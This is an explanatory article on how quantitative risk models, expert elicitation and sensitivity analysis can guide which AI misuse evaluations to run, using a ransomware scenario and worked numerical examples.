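# Using risk models to decide which AI evaluations to run

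## What is a risk model, and why use one to choose evaluations?

An AI evaluation is any test or study that measures what an AI system can do, what it tends to do, or what it enables people to do. AI developers, government institutes and independent researchers run evaluations to find out whether a system could contribute to serious harm, for example by helping criminals break into computer networks or helping someone make a dangerous pathogen. There are always more possible evaluations than anyone can run. For cyber risk alone, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) counts 560 combinations of attacker, target and attack type, any of which could justify several tests. Evaluators have a fixed budget, limited time before release and, if they are outsiders, limited access to the AI system, so someone has to decide what to test first and what to leave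 untested.

A risk model is a structured account of how a hazard leads to harm, with a probability or quantity attached to each part. Most of these numbers are uncertain, so the modeller gives each one a range. One way to choose the next evaluation is to find the part whose range adds the most uncertainty to the estimate of total risk, and to evaluate that part.

The choice matters because evaluations differ considerably in price and in how closely they reflect real harm. A benchmark is a standardised set of tasks that developers can run automatically on many AI systems. It is cheap, but its tasks are only proxies for what an attacker would do. In red-teaming, experts try to get a system to produce specific harmful behaviour. An uplift study compares how people perform a task with and without AI help. Murray and colleagues consider red-teaming and uplift studies the most comprehensive options,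 but both take a lot of money and design work, and their results apply to only one AI model and soon go out of date. An evaluator who picks the wrong uplift study may not be able to run another before the next model is released.

### The parts of a risk model

Someone who locks a bicycle outside a railway station every day runs a risk with much the same structure as a cyber attack. A risk scenario is one specific path to harm: who acts, against what, and how. Here a passing thief cuts the lock and rides away. The owner can estimate the risk as

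> expected loss per year = attempts per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × loss per theft

and each input on the right is a risk factor. Murray and colleagues write AI risk the same way, as the product of how often something sets a harmful sequence of events in motion, the probability that the sequence runs to completion, and the harm that results. The ingredients are not new. As Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, point out, Kaplan and Garrick had already described risk in 1981 as a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences.

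Most of the work in estimating risk goes into the probability term, which can depend on several steps. A ransomware gang, for example, has to get into a network, gain administrator rights, spread to other machines and then encrypt the files. If every step is necessary, the probability that the whole attack succeeds is the product of the probabilities of each step given that the earlier ones succeeded. With four steps at 50% each, about 6% of attempts succeed. An AI system that made one step certain would double that figure, and one that made all four certain would multiply it by sixteen. Evaluators who look at one capability at a time can miss this combined effect.

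Uplift is how much access to an AI system changes a risk factor or the total risk. Cheap battery-powered angle grinders gave bicycle thieves a similar kind of uplift, because more locks fail and perhaps more people try to steal bicycles. Murray and colleagues estimate the number of attackers separately from the number of attempts each makes, because an AI system might draw new people into crime or just let existing criminals work faster.

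The owner cannot know what next year will cost, partly because whether a thief walks past on a given evening is a matter of chance. No research will remove this aleatory uncertainty. But the owner also doesn't know how common theft is at that station. This is epistemic uncertainty, a lack of knowledge, and an afternoon spent reading police statistics would reduce it. When an evaluation narrows a risk estimate, it does so by reducing epistemic uncertainty.

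It matters which factor the owner investigates. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the owner would learn very little about the risk from testing the lock, although that is the obvious thing to test. Say the owner believes that thieves make between one attempt in ten years and one attempt a year, that between 40% and 60% of attempts succeed, and that a theft costs €500. The expected yearly loss is then between €20 and €300. If the owner tested the lock and learned that it fails exactly half the time, the range would still be €25 to €250. If the owner learned instead that thieves make three attempts in ten years, the range would shrink to between €60 and €90.

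A real model has far more factors, and multiplying all the worst cases together gives a range too wide to be useful, so modellers use a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws one value for each factor from its range of plausible values, calculates the resulting risk, and repeats this thousands of times. The results form a distribution, which lets readers make statements such as "there is an X% probability that annual damage exceeds Y dollars". In the simulations of Murray and colleagues, the randomness represents only experts' uncertainty about the factors, not luck in individual attacks. This simplification is convenient here because, if the model is right about how the factors fit together, better evidence could in principle narrow the whole spread.

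### What developers test against now

Most developers of the most advanced ("frontier") AI systems organise their safety evaluations around capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a system could cause severe harm unless the developer adds safeguards. Developers run evaluations to find out whether a new system has reached a threshold. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, compared the policies of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that most contain such thresholds.

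Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) is still built around thresholds. Google identifies the main foreseeable scenarios in which a model could lead to severe harm, and sets each critical threshold at the minimal set of capabilities the model would need. At this stage, it doesn't estimate how likely each scenario is or how much harm it would cause. If a model reaches none of the thresholds, Google deems its risk acceptable. If a model reaches one, Google weighs factors such as the strength of its safeguards and the history of similar incidents, and it concedes that such assessments will often be partly subjective.

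Anthropic has moved further from pure thresholds. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the company's first policy tied capability levels to required safeguards and promised a pause if the safeguards were not ready. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The version in force since July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), keeps the thresholds as recommendations for the whole industry, alongside the company's own plans. It also requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, analysing the risk that remains after safeguards for each threat and then the overall risk. This is much closer to risk modelling, although the required contents do not include a numerical estimate of harm. Anthropic also says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a system has passed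 a threshold.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers a short list of tracked categories, including biological and chemical capabilities. A system reaches the High level if it could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and the Critical level if it could open up unprecedented ones. OpenAI was still using this scheme on 7 August 2026, when it published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It had concluded from internal evaluations and expert assessments that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released.

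A reader can learn from such a verdict that the model may be capable enough to worry about, but not how many attackers would use it, against whom, or with what losses. This gap is the core of the complaint about current practice from SaferAI, the AI risk management nonprofit that produced both Murray's and Touzet's papers. Murray and colleagues object that the frameworks set limits on capabilities, which are only the source of risk, and leave out how attackers behave and what they attack. Touzet and colleagues argue that a capability score is an input to a risk model, and that developers have been treating it as the output. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) makes the wider point that emerging frontier safety practices often conflict with established risk management. The safety standard the paper relies on most, ISO/IEC Guide 51, defines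 risk by the probability and severity of harm.

Threshold tests are sometimes enough, because the factors above are multiplied together. If a system plainly cannot do something that a scenario requires of it, that scenario contributes almost nothing to the risk the system adds, and nobody needs to estimate the other factors. A threshold test is then sufficient and takes little effort. It is less useful once a system passes, or once its developer can no longer rule out that it would. The developer then needs to know how much risk the system adds, and a pass-or-fail result helps little with that.

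### The proposal of December 2025

In a December 2025 paper from SaferAI, Murray and colleagues say that one use of risk models is to guide evaluation priorities "by identifying the largest sources of uncertainty" and the places where further evaluations would have the greatest impact. They describe two ways to do this. An analyst can run a sensitivity analysis, which attributes the uncertainty of the result to the separate inputs, and see which factor's uncertainty most affects the upper bound of the risk. Or the analyst can look at the experts who supplied the numbers and find the disagreement between them that most affects the total risk estimate.

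Murray and colleagues expect that quantities, such as the number of attacks, will at first need more attention than probabilities, because a quantity, unlike a probability, can exceed 1. If they are right, the first thing to study may well be the attackers rather than the AI system, just as police statistics helped the bicycle owner more than bolt cutters did.

Without such a ranking, people often choose evaluations for convenience. Touzet and colleagues observe that in published attempts to quantify AI risk, what researchers quantify depends more on what they can already measure than on which steps matter in a causal scenario. They add that a risk model can also reveal steps on the path to harm for which no adequate test exists.

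Even a model without numbers helps a little here, since it places every benchmark and uplift study on a path to harm. The argument for adding numbers is mostly that other people can show when they are wrong. If a model predicts that AI will multiply damages by ten and the yearly figures don't change, somebody has to revise the model, whereas almost any outcome is consistent with a prediction of "significant" damage. Touzet and colleagues don't claim that quantitative estimates are more accurate than qualitative ones, and they warn that people give too much weight to numbers that look precise.

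This argument is about what risk models make possible. Murray and colleagues say that evaluators should maximise the value of information, which they explain as changing the uncertainty around the risk as much as possible. They don't distinguish this from the meaning in decision theory, where the value of information depends on whether it would change what someone does.

### The nuclear precedent and other industries

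The usual precedent is nuclear power. Regulators in the United States long argued that physical barriers would stop any release of radiation, even in the worst accident. In 1966 experts recognised that a meltdown in a large reactor could breach those barriers, so regulators had to argue instead that such accidents were very improbable, which required estimating their probabilities. In 1975 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, or WASH-1400, the first systematic use of probabilistic methods on reactor accidents. The study combined event trees, which trace the possible consequences of an initial fault, with fault trees, which trace a failure back to its causes. It found that seemingly minor events contributed more to accident risk than the catastrophic failures regulators had concentrated on.

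The study drew intense criticism, and in 1979 the Commission partly rejected its findings. That same year, the reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had a partial meltdown after a cascade of equipment failures and human errors. Touzet and colleagues write that traditional analysis had struggled to predict this kind of accident and that the new methods were well suited to it. A single accident could not confirm the study's disputed estimates of how often accidents happen, but it did support the study's judgement about where the danger lay. That is encouraging for anyone who wants to set priorities with a rough model. But WASH-1400 ranked contributors to risk, while SaferAI proposes to rank contributors to uncertainty. A step that adds a lot of well-understood risk needs a safeguard rather than more testing. Nuclear analysts could also draw on records of component failures, for which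 AI has no good equivalent yet.

Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power with four other fields and found that each combines probabilistic modelling with deterministic analysis. In deterministic analysis, engineers check a system against fixed criteria without considering how likely the test conditions are.

| Field | Probabilistic side | Deterministic side |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Estimated frequency of core damage, of radioactive release and of effects on the public | The plant must withstand a set list of severe accidents, such as a burst coolant pipe |
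| Civil aviation | Hazards placed on a matrix of likelihood and severity | An aircraft must still climb after an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off |
| Finance | The loss a portfolio should stay within on, say, 95% of days, and the average loss on the other days | Regulators' stress tests with fixed scenarios, such as a severe recession |
| Cybersecurity | Monte Carlo estimates of yearly losses in money | Severity scores for known vulnerabilities, which largely ignore the odds of an attack |
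| US Navy submarines | Occasional use for new technology, such as lithium-ion batteries | Verifiable evidence from measurements or tests for every safety requirement |

The Navy's submarine programme, SUBSAFE, does not accept probabilistic estimates for certification, because nobody can verify them. This objection to risk modelling applies with more force to AI, where most of the inputs are expert judgements. But AI developers cannot really use the Navy's alternative. Touzet and colleagues stress that developers have no first-principles blueprint of how their systems work, and so cannot give the kind of guarantee that a hull test gives. A risk model also does not need to be as reliable for choosing a test as for certifying a vessel, because the test then supplies evidence that others can check.

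Cybersecurity is probably the closest match to AI misuse. Victims often keep breaches secret, and attackers don't publish their failures. Attackers also adapt to each new defence, so a risk model based on past data soon becomes outdated. Evaluators would also have to redo any ranking of the model's uncertainties as attackers and AI systems change.

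## How do evaluation results enter a risk model?

In autumn 2025, Anthropic's AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of the tasks in Cybench, a benchmark of hacking puzzles. To work out what that score means for the risk of ransomware attacks on companies, analysts have to translate it into numbers of attackers, success rates and financial losses. Murray and colleagues do this in six steps. They choose scenarios, break each one into risk factors, estimate what each factor would be without AI, pick the tests that will serve as evidence, ask experts what a given test result would mean for each factor, and combine the answers into an estimate of total risk.

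*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of cyber attack. Human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one of them, a ransomware attack on a medium-sized company, so it is the best example.

### Choosing a scenario and splitting it into steps

Murray and colleagues take their categories of actors, targets and vectors (types of attack) from existing lists where they can, so that others can repeat the exercise. For actors, they use a scale from the research organisation RAND that runs from OC1, a hobbyist, to OC5, a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states. They narrow hundreds of combinations to nine by favouring attacks that have been common and dropping combinations that are unrealistic, that nearly duplicate another, or where they expect AI to make little difference.

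This pruning strongly affects which evaluations can look worthwhile later. Dropping a scenario because AI seems unlikely to help requires guessing what the model is supposed to estimate. The preference for common attacks also biases the selection against new ones, such as an AI agent attacking self-driving cars. Murray and colleagues accept this bias because they only look 12 months ahead and expect novel attacks to make up a fairly small part of the risk in that time.

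In the ransomware scenario, a gang of about ten people with around $1 million (an actor at level OC3) attacks a company with 75 to 250 employees. The gang rents its ransomware from a larger criminal group and gets in through a known, unpatched flaw in one of the company's public web applications. It copies the company's files, encrypts the originals, and demands about $100,000 to unlock them and keep the copies private.

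The model has four kinds of factor: how many such gangs there are, how many attacks each attempts per year, how likely an attack is to succeed, and how much damage a successful one does. Murray and colleagues split the success probability into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue that groups what attackers do into 14 tactics. A tactic becomes a step only if failing at it would make the whole attack fail. They leave out persistence, which means keeping access after a restart or a password change, because gangs now often finish within a day. They also leave out evading the victim's defences. Every attack requires it, but the other steps already include the chance of getting caught, so a separate step would count the same failure twice.

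How finely to split an attack into steps is a matter of judgement. Narrow steps are easier to estimate because an expert has fewer things to keep in mind, and they suit benchmarks, which usually test narrow skills. They also help show where the uncertainty comes from. An evaluator who knows only that an expert expects the whole attack to succeed between 1% and 30% of the time can't tell what to test, but the choice is much easier if most of that range turns out to come from one step.

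An expert who estimates a whole stage draws on knowledge of how it usually turns out, by whatever route. Once the modeller lists specific routes, any route that nobody thought of counts as impossible. Two experts may also picture different methods for the same small step, and combining their answers may then describe an attack that no real gang would carry out. Finer models also take more work, because every extra factor requires several more estimates from each expert.

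Murray and colleagues therefore stop splitting a step once an expert can estimate it. They also keep a stage whole if there are data on how often it succeeds but not on how attackers do it. Some estimates are still hard. For example, a gang may move from machine to machine many times in one attack, and the expert has to give a single probability that covers all those moves. It is also disputed whether splitting an attack into steps works better than asking experts for the total risk directly.

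### The attack without AI

Uplift needs a starting point, so the next job is to estimate each factor for a world in which attackers get no real help from AI. Murray and colleagues use crime statistics, incident reports and past cases, mostly from before criminals adopted AI widely. These are their baseline values for the number of attacks and for the uncertain steps up to the theft of the files:

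| Risk factor | Low (5th percentile) | Most likely | High (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs of this kind | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Getting into the network | 25% | 60% | 90% |
| Running malicious code | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 25% | 70% | 90% |
| Exploring the network | 70% | 85% | 95% |
| Moving to other machines | 50% | 65% | 80% |
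| Collecting valuable files | 75% | 90% | 95% |
| Keeping control from outside | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Getting the files out | 70% | 85% | 90% |

A lot of guesswork goes into such a table. To arrive at ten gangs, Murray and colleagues start with about 700 groups that rent ransomware, which they estimate from the known size of one large network. They assume that roughly a third of these are ten-person gangs, that 40% of those go after companies of this size, and that 40% of the remainder both steal and encrypt data. Finally, they take 29% of what is left, because a survey found that 29% of ransomware attacks began with an unpatched flaw. The estimate ranges from 1 to 40 gangs, depending on how generous the assumptions are at each stage.

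The estimated number of attempts is no more certain. A calculation from working hours gives 150 a year, one from past successes gives 350, and one from how often a gang needs a payout to stay motivated gives 400. The risk model uses 200. The calculation from past successes divides the number of known successes by an assumed success rate of about 10%, which comes from the model's own estimates for the attack steps. If those estimates are wrong, the number of attempts is probably wrong too.

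A cyber security expert reviews each baseline. To test whether such a review catches mistakes, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities in a ransomware model, along with the reasons given for them, and sent the model to a reviewer. The reviewer objected to all three. This is encouraging, but there was only one reviewer, who knew that some values might be false, and two of the objections were mild. For example, the researchers had raised the chance of running malicious code from 50% to 85%, and the reviewer called it "probably a little high" and suggested 60%.

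### Which tests can serve as evidence

Ideally, analysts would observe how often gangs with a given AI system get past each step. Nobody has such data, so the model relies on key risk indicators, which are measurable results that serve as indirect evidence about a factor. Murray and colleagues consider four sources:

| Evidence | Cost | Realism | How soon it goes out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Low, since testing is automatic | Tasks only resemble parts of an attack | Slowly: the same test works on new systems until they get nearly everything right |
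| Red-teaming | High | Experts try to draw out the harmful behaviour itself | Quickly: results apply to one AI model |
| Uplift studies | High | People carry out a task with and without AI | Quickly: results apply to one AI model |
| Incident reports | No experiment needed, but reports are scarce | Actual harm | Quickly: they describe older AI systems |

Uplift studies come closest to measuring the inputs to a risk model, but some of the most important studies are impossible to run. Murray and colleagues point out, for example, that nobody can run a realistic study of elite state hackers attacking an espionage target. Uplift studies also cover only existing AI systems. An estimate tied to benchmark tasks can cover a system not yet built, as long as experts can imagine what a system that solves those tasks could do.

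They therefore use only benchmarks for now. A benchmark has to be unsaturated, meaning that the best systems still score well below the maximum. Researchers in the field must accept it as a sound measure, and its tasks must be relevant to the steps of the attack. Three further rules simplify the later steps. The scoring must not depend on another AI system, because a change to that system would make old scores incomparable. The tasks should be realistic and substantial, which rules out multiple-choice tests, and it must be possible to rank them by difficulty.

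Murray and colleagues considered two dozen cyber benchmarks and kept two. Cybench has 40 "capture the flag" puzzles of the kind hackers solve in competitions, and their difficulty is measured by how long the fastest human team took. BountyBench has 40 real software flaws that companies paid outsiders to find. Its tasks have no reliable difficulty measure, so the researchers had a language model rank them in several ways, for instance by repeatedly picking the easiest task left. They then used a points system to merge the rankings and asked a human expert to check part of the result.

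The researchers then assign one benchmark to each factor. They use Cybench for steps that involve cryptography or the creative use of tools, and BountyBench for breaking into working systems. Neither benchmark tests social engineering (manipulating people), so the researchers assume that a system good at the hacking tasks would be better at this too. This gap illustrates Touzet and colleagues' point that a risk model can reveal missing tests. An evaluator who wants to reduce uncertainty about such a step may have to build a new test first.

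### What the experts have to estimate

Experts must now connect the benchmark to the factor. Murray and colleagues ask them to imagine an AI system for which a certain benchmark task is the hardest it can solve, and to estimate how likely a gang with full access to that system would be to succeed at this step. This means the system succeeds more than nine times out of ten on that task and on every easier one, and mostly fails on harder ones. The experts should also consider what else such a system could probably do, because the benchmark task may have little to do with the step.

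Experts give estimates for about five tasks of increasing difficulty. For running malicious code, where the baseline is 50%, an expert might say 52%, 55%, 62%, 70% and 78% (these numbers are invented). The analysts can draw a curve through the five points. When a new AI system comes out, an evaluator runs the benchmark, finds the hardest task that the system reliably solves, and reads the value off the curve. For the best systems of late 2025, Murray and colleagues chose a Cybench task called Labyrinth Linguist as the hardest one reliably solved. The method is approximate because AI systems don't pass tasks exactly in order of difficulty.

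The experts give their answers through the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate). Each expert first studies the risk model and the background data alone and writes down estimates with reasons. The experts then meet to discuss their answers, especially where they disagree most, and each makes a second estimate in private. They don't have to agree or change their minds. Finally, the organisers combine the second estimates. Working alone at the start keeps a confident speaker from influencing everyone's first estimates, and the discussion lets experts notice when they have read a question differently.

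For every answer, the protocol asks for four numbers:

1. the lowest plausible value
2. the highest plausible value
3. the best guess
4. how confident the expert is, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies between the lowest and the highest

This format is meant to reduce overconfidence by having experts choose their own range and then judge how much they trust it. The range covers only epistemic uncertainty, which here means uncertainty about the average success rate over many attacks. The analysts need these ranges to compare factors and find the most uncertain one.

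A benchmark result determines which point on the curve to use, but it doesn't narrow the range of expert estimates at that point. If experts put the chance of completing a step at anywhere between 40% and 90% with a system that solves a certain task, running the benchmark again will not narrow that range. The evaluator would need evidence about how solving the task relates to success at the step, such as an uplift study in which people attempt the step with that system.

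The process takes a lot of work. In the ransomware study, Murray and colleagues approached 43 cyber security experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each expert had to produce 50 estimates per round, covering five tasks for each of ten factors, with ranges and reasons. The estimates still contained some mistakes. One expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account, and another gave the same answer for all five tasks of a factor.

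To save effort, the researchers do not ask about uplift for steps with a high baseline probability. Murray and colleagues' methodology excludes steps above 85%, and the cyber study also excludes steps at exactly 85%. A step that already succeeds 85% of the time can improve by a factor of at most 1.18, while one at 50% could double. This is sensible for a single step, but in the ransomware model it applies to four of the uncertain steps in the table above: exploring the network, collecting files, keeping control and getting the files out. If AI made all four certain to succeed, attacks would succeed about 70% more often, and the model would not include that increase.

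### Combining the answers

For an attack in which every step has to work, the formula is again the product of the conditional step probabilities:

> P(path) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

Sometimes an attacker has several ways to reach the same goal and can try them all. The attacker then fails only if every one of them fails, so

> P(at least one path works) = 1 − (1 − P₁) × (1 − P₂) × … × (1 − Pₙ)

A gang might gain administrator rights by exploiting a software flaw or by stealing stored passwords. If the first worked half the time and the second 40% of the time, at least one would work 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 70% of the time. This formula assumes that the paths are independent and that the gang can try both. Murray and colleagues separately treat cases where trying one path rules out the other, for instance because the first attempt would expose the gang. Such formulas often include a small extra term, called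 a leak, for paths that nobody has modelled. Murray and colleagues set the leak to zero for simplicity, although they don't claim to have found every path.

Putting the most likely values from the table into the first formula gives a success rate of about 8% for the steps up to the theft of the files. This is a useful rough check, but the expected success rate may be quite different, because the most likely value of an uncertain quantity can be far from its average. To calculate the expected rate, the analysts need to turn each expert's answers into a full distribution.

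For probabilities they use the Beta distribution, which covers only values between 0 and 1. Its density at a value x is proportional to

> x^(α−1) × (1 − x)^(β−1)

where α and β set the position and width of the peak. With α = 8 and β = 4, for example, the most likely value is 70% and the average is 67%. A computer looks for the α and β that best match the expert's best guess and range. It usually can't match them perfectly, since it has two numbers to adjust and three to fit.

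Quantities such as the number of gangs have no natural upper limit, so Murray and colleagues use a PERT distribution, which is a Beta distribution stretched between a lowest value a and a highest value b. With m as the most likely value, its average is

> μ = (a + 4m + b) / 6

If there were at least 1 gang, most likely 10 and at most 40, the average would be 13.5. In practice the computer also has to find the distribution's limits, a and b, because the expert's range is not an absolute limit. The fitted distribution still has a maximum, which is a weakness when modelling damage, because a few extremely expensive attacks may account for much of the total. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably underestimates the risk in such cases and recommend modelling extreme losses separately.

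Each round of the Monte Carlo simulation picks one expert at random, with equal probability, and draws every value from that expert's distributions. Using one expert per round matters because someone who expects AI to help a lot with one step will often expect it to help a lot with the next.

Suppose one expert gives each of two steps a 20% chance of success and another gives each step 80%. If each run of the simulation uses one expert's answers for both steps, the chance of passing both is either 4% or 64%, with an average of 34%. If the simulation mixes the experts' answers freely, it will often combine 20% with 80%. This lowers the average to 25% and replaces much of the disagreement with moderate results that neither expert believes.

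### Language models in place of experts

The nine scenarios needed thousands of estimates, far more than the nine experts could have provided, so Murray and colleagues used simulated experts for the other eight scenarios. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 five different personas, including a security professional who stages practice attacks on companies and a cautious compliance officer. For each estimate, the model first analysed the benchmark task and what a system able to solve it could do. It then set a plausible range, weighed the arguments, checked whether the answer made sense and gave a final value. The researchers also told the model that it had been overconfident in the past. They left out group discussion because a second round did not noticeably improve the estimates.

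Before relying on this procedure, the researchers ran four tests, which Murray and colleagues summarise. The language model could infer the difficulty of Cybench puzzles from their descriptions. Its estimates of uplift generally rose with task difficulty, and they moved in the right direction when the researchers made the attacker more skilled or the defences stronger. Its answers also closely followed the trend and reasoning of one of two groups of human experts. Separately, its estimates differed by at most 3.6 percentage points depending on whether it was given an AI system's result on Cybench or on BountyBench.

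Most of these tests show that the estimates are consistent, not that they are correct. Agreement with one of two human groups is also weak support, since the other group gave different estimates. The most informative check is the ransomware scenario, for which both people and the language model gave estimates. For probabilities, the simulated experts were within 6% of the humans on average and never differed by more than 15%. For quantities such as the number of gangs, they were up to 70% lower. They also sometimes gave a lower value for a harder task than for an easier one, which makes no sense when a system that can solve the harder task can by definition solve the easier one. Murray and colleagues had a human expert check all the simulated values for implausible ones.

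The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the humans did. Murray and colleagues suggest that the personas may be too similar. This may not matter much for a rough estimate of total risk. But someone choosing evaluations looks at the spread of the answers, and five personas of the same language model may agree on a number that human experts would dispute.

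## How is the largest source of uncertainty found?

A Monte Carlo simulation shows how uncertain the total risk is, but not which input contributes most to that uncertainty. Analysts use sensitivity analysis to identify that input. Several methods exist, and they can rank one model's inputs differently.

A small example with invented numbers makes them easier to compare. It covers one kind of cyber attack and has the same four kinds of factor as SaferAI's cyber models:

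> yearly risk = actors × attempts per actor × probability of success × damage per success

| Factor | Low (5th percentile) | Median | High (95th percentile) | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Attempts per actor | 2 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Probability of success | 2% | 6.3% | 20% | 10 |
| Damage per success | $0.3m | $1.6m | $9m | 30 |

The factors are independent, so learning one gives no information about the others. Each is approximately lognormal, meaning its logarithm approximately follows a bell curve. For example, the number of actors is as likely to be more than three times its median as less than a third of it. A probability can't be exactly lognormal, because a lognormal quantity has no upper limit, but the chance of exceeding 100% here is only about 1 in 25,000.

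Multiplying the factors gives a median risk of about $42m a year and a 90% range from $1.8m to $980m. The top of that range is about 560 times the bottom.

### Varying one input at a time

The simplest method is to vary one factor from its low value to its high value while holding the other three at their medians. Varying the number of actors moves the risk from $4m to $416m a year. The range is $8m to $228m for damage, $13m to $131m for the success probability, and $21m to $83m for attempts. This calculation is easy to follow and ranks the factors in a plausible order.

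But the effect of one factor depends on the values of the others. An analyst who changes one factor at a time and holds the rest at their medians will miss this. Going from 10 to 1,000 actors adds about $410m a year when the other factors are at their medians, $12m when they are all at their low values, and $14 billion when they are all at their high values.

The statistician Max Morris proposed a remedy in 1991, which is to repeat the exercise from many random starting points. For a model f with inputs x₁ to xₖ, each step measures

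> effect of input i = [f(x₁, …, xᵢ + Δ, …, xₖ) − f(x₁, …, xᵢ, …, xₖ)] / Δ

where Δ is a fixed step size. A large average effect means that the input matters. If the effect also varies a lot between starting points, the input interacts with others or has a curved effect, although the method can't distinguish between the two.

Morris's method needs few runs of the model. *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (Francom and Nachtsheim, 2025) applies it to a model of material strength with ten inputs. With 44 runs, the method identified the same top three inputs as an analysis that required much more computation. This is a big advantage if one run takes hours. A computer can run the four-factor model above millions of times in a few seconds, so there is little reason to use Morris's method for it.

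### Shares of the variance

Variance is the average squared distance of a quantity from its mean. In 1993 the mathematician Ilya Sobol published a way to divide the variance of a model's output among its inputs. If Y is the output and Xᵢ is one input, the first-order Sobol index is

> Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

Here E[Y | Xᵢ] is the average output when the analyst fixes Xᵢ at one value and lets the other inputs vary. To calculate the index, the analyst finds this average for many values of Xᵢ, takes the variance of the averages, and divides it by the total variance of the output. The index is the fraction by which that total variance would fall, on average, if someone learned Xᵢ exactly.

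This is easy to do by hand if Y is the logarithm of the risk. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

> log risk = log actors + log attempts + log probability + log damage

When independent terms are summed, their variances add. For lognormal factors, the variance of each factor's logarithm is proportional to the square of log(high ÷ low). In base 10, the squares are 4 for actors, 0.36 for attempts, 1 for the success probability and 2.18 for damage. Dividing each by their total of 7.54 shows that actors contribute about 53% of the variance, attempts 5%, the success probability 13% and damage 29%.

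Learning the exact number of actors would shrink the 90% range of the risk from about 560-fold to 76-fold. Learning the damage would leave it at about 210-fold, the success probability at 360-fold and the number of attempts at 480-fold. Even a perfect evaluation of how well AI helps attackers succeed, which is what most AI tests are about, would therefore narrow the range fairly little here.

Removing more than half of the variance still leaves a 76-fold range, because the width of the range depends on the square root of the variance and so shrinks more slowly. Learning both the number of actors and the damage would leave a 15-fold range.

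Learning the number of actors doesn't necessarily make the risk look smaller either. The 95th percentile of the risk would fall from $980 million to about $360 million if there were 100 actors, but rise to $3.6 billion if there were 1,000, even though the estimate would be equally precise in both cases.

First-order indices can miss inputs that matter only in combination with others. *A new uncertainty importance measure* (Borgonovo, 2007) reports a test on a standard formula with three inputs. The third input explains only 2% of the variance by itself, but it is involved in 28% when its interactions are counted.

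The total index, which Toshimitsu Homma and Andrea Saltelli introduced in 1996, includes these interactions:

> Tᵢ = E[Var(Y | all inputs except Xᵢ)] / Var(Y)

The total index of Xᵢ is the share of the variance that would remain, on average, if someone learned every input except Xᵢ. If it equals the first-order index, the input has no interactions. Plischke and Borgonovo explain in *What about totals?* that the total index shows whether the output depends on an input at all, so analysts use it to find inputs they can safely fix. An evaluator can use the first-order index to look for the best single input to learn, and the total index to decide which inputs to ignore.

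### The same model in dollars

The shares above describe the logarithm of the risk. If the analyst calculates Sobol indices for the risk in dollars instead, the picture looks quite different, although nobody has changed any of the factors:

| Factor | Share of the variance of log risk | First-order index in dollars | Total index in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | 53% | 15.5% | 88% |
| Attempts per actor | 5% | 0.5% | 17% |
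| Probability of success | 13% | 1.6% | 40% |
| Damage per success | 29% | 4.9% | 67% |
| Interactions | 0% | 77.5% | (counted above) |

The total indices add up to more than 100% because each interaction counts towards every factor involved in it.

Interactions dominate because the model multiplies the factors together. A thousand actors cause enormous losses only if they also succeed often and do a lot of damage. Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition, which removes the interactions.

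Wide ranges make the effect stronger. Borgonovo also studied a small nuclear safety model with seven lognormal inputs. The first-order indices added up to 94% when the high value of each input was four times the low one, but only 57% when it was 36 times the low one. Ranges that wide are common in AI risk models, such as the baseline estimate of 1 to 40 ransomware gangs in the previous section.

The dollar variance also depends on extremely rare outcomes. In the four-factor example, half of the variance comes from fewer than one in 10,000 runs, and in those runs attackers cause losses of more than $60 billion a year. A simulation with a few thousand runs will probably miss these cases or include one by luck, so the indices will change from one simulation to the next.

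This also happens in real engineering models. Becker (2014), in *Improvement of the Reliability and Robustness of Variance-Based Sensitivity Analysis*, simulated a planned store for nuclear waste 3,000 times. The 25 runs with the highest radiation doses accounted for half of the variance. Plischke (2013), in *Transformations and Invariance in Global Sensitivity Analysis*, shows the same problem with two lognormal inputs multiplied together. On the original scale, their exact first-order indices are 1.2% and 36.4%, but the estimates did not settle. The estimates did settle on the logarithmic scale, where the shares are 20% and 80%, but the analyst can't convert these back into the dollar shares.

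### Why the choice of scale matters

In the four-factor example, the factors rank in the same order on both scales. This is always true when a model only multiplies independent lognormal factors. With other distributions, changing the scale can change which factor ranks first.

Suppose an attack normally costs $1m a year. There is a 50% chance that an existing defence prevents 99% of the losses and, independently, a 5% chance that the attack spreads and costs ten times as much. On the logarithmic scale, the defence accounts for 95% of the variance, because it might reduce the loss a hundredfold. In dollars, the defence has a first-order index of 21% and the possible spread has one of 40%. Someone choosing what to study would therefore pick the defence if they measured losses on the logarithmic scale, but the spread if they measured them in dollars.

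The logarithmic scale suits someone who wants to know the risk to within a certain factor. It treats a rise from $1,000 to $1m as equal in importance to a rise from $1m to $1 billion, which is a strange way to set priorities for preventing harm. Dollars are a better measure of what is at stake, but a few extreme runs can then determine the whole ranking.

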